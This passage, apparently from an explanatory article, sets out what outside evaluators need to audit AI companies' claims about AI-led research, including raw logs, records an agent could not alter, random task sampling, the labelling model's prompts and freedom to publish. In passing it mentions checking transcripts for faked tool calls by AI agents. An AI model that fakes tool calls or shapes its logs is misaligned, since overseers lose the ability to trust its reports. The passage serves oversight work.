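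In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. METR has since published its own estimate of how much Anthropic's research has accelerated. Illinois will require audits starting in 2028. Embedded evaluators and auditors can still end up checking only a summary, so what they can verify depends more on their terms of access than on their title.

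A reviewer needs the raw logs, with the time of each action and the identifiers that link one agent's work to another's. The reviewer should also see records the agent could not have written to, such as network traffic and the logs of outside services. Wijk and colleagues had neither, so they had to estimate times and could look for signs of faked tool calls only in the transcripts. For an autonomy figure, the reviewer also needs records of approvals and corrections made outside the scaffold.

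The reviewer should draw the sample from a complete list of runs or tasks. If the company picks the examples, it can leave out the ones that reflect badly on it, even without meaning to. To check the claim that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research work, for instance, a reviewer could draw 400 tasks at random from the company's list of about 15,000 and have people rate them. If each task counted equally and the true share were 26%, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. The reviewer would also have to check that the list is complete, because work missing from it cannot be sampled.

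When an AI model assigned the labels, the reviewer needs its exact prompts, its version and the material it read. A prompt that counts any mention of a colleague as human involvement will produce a different figure from one that requires an instruction or approval. With the prompts, the reviewer can repeat the rating using another company's model and have people label some of the same cases. Disagreements between the labels would show which definitions or types of task affect the result most.

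Finally, the reviewer needs the right to publish findings, including ones the company dislikes. OpenAI could redact the report on the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic had a veto over METR's review of its risk report. Companies have legitimate reasons to protect credentials, customers' data and details that would help someone repeat an attack. They can protect these by letting reviewers work on site and by agreeing in advance on narrow grounds for redaction. Someone other than the company should settle disputes about those grounds, and the published report should state where text was removed and why.
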